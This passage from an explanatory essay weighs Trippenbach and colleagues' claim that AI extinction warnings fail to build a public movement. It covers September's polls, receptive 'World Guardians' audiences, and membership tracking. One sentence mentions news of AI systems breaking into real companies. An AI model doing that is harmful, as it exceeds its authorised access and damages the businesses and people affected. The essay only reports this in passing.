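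People can also name AI as a possible cause of extinction without mobilizing. There were no mass protests in September, and the polls mostly measured worry and support for rules. That fits Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that extinction warnings don't produce a movement. But three weeks is a short time to build one, and the warnings came alongside news of AI systems breaking into real companies, the kind of concrete story the researchers recommend. September therefore doesn't clearly support or undermine their claim.

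A movement also doesn't need a majority. If 2% of American adults were ready to campaign against extinction from AI, that would be more than five million people, but extinction could still come last in a MaxDiff test because of how the other 98% answered. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to concentrate on receptive groups. One such group, the "World Guardians," consists of an estimated 31 million people in five countries who vote, sign petitions and worry about problems beyond their own lives. The MaxDiff test was a separate survey, so it doesn't show whether extinction messages work better on World Guardians than on everyone else.

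Warnings can also work without a mass movement if they reach people with power. In September senators proposed rules, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a slowdown. But Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that politicians will act against the technology industry unless voters care about the issue. They hope that anger over jobs and chatbot suicides will lead to safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

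Trippenbach and colleagues suggest tracking campaign groups' membership and donations, which would be better evidence of mobilization than internet searches or another poll about concern. The records would also have to cover the months before September, and it would help to know why each person joined. Totals alone would not distinguish someone who joined because of a nearby data center from someone who joined after reading Coxon's post.
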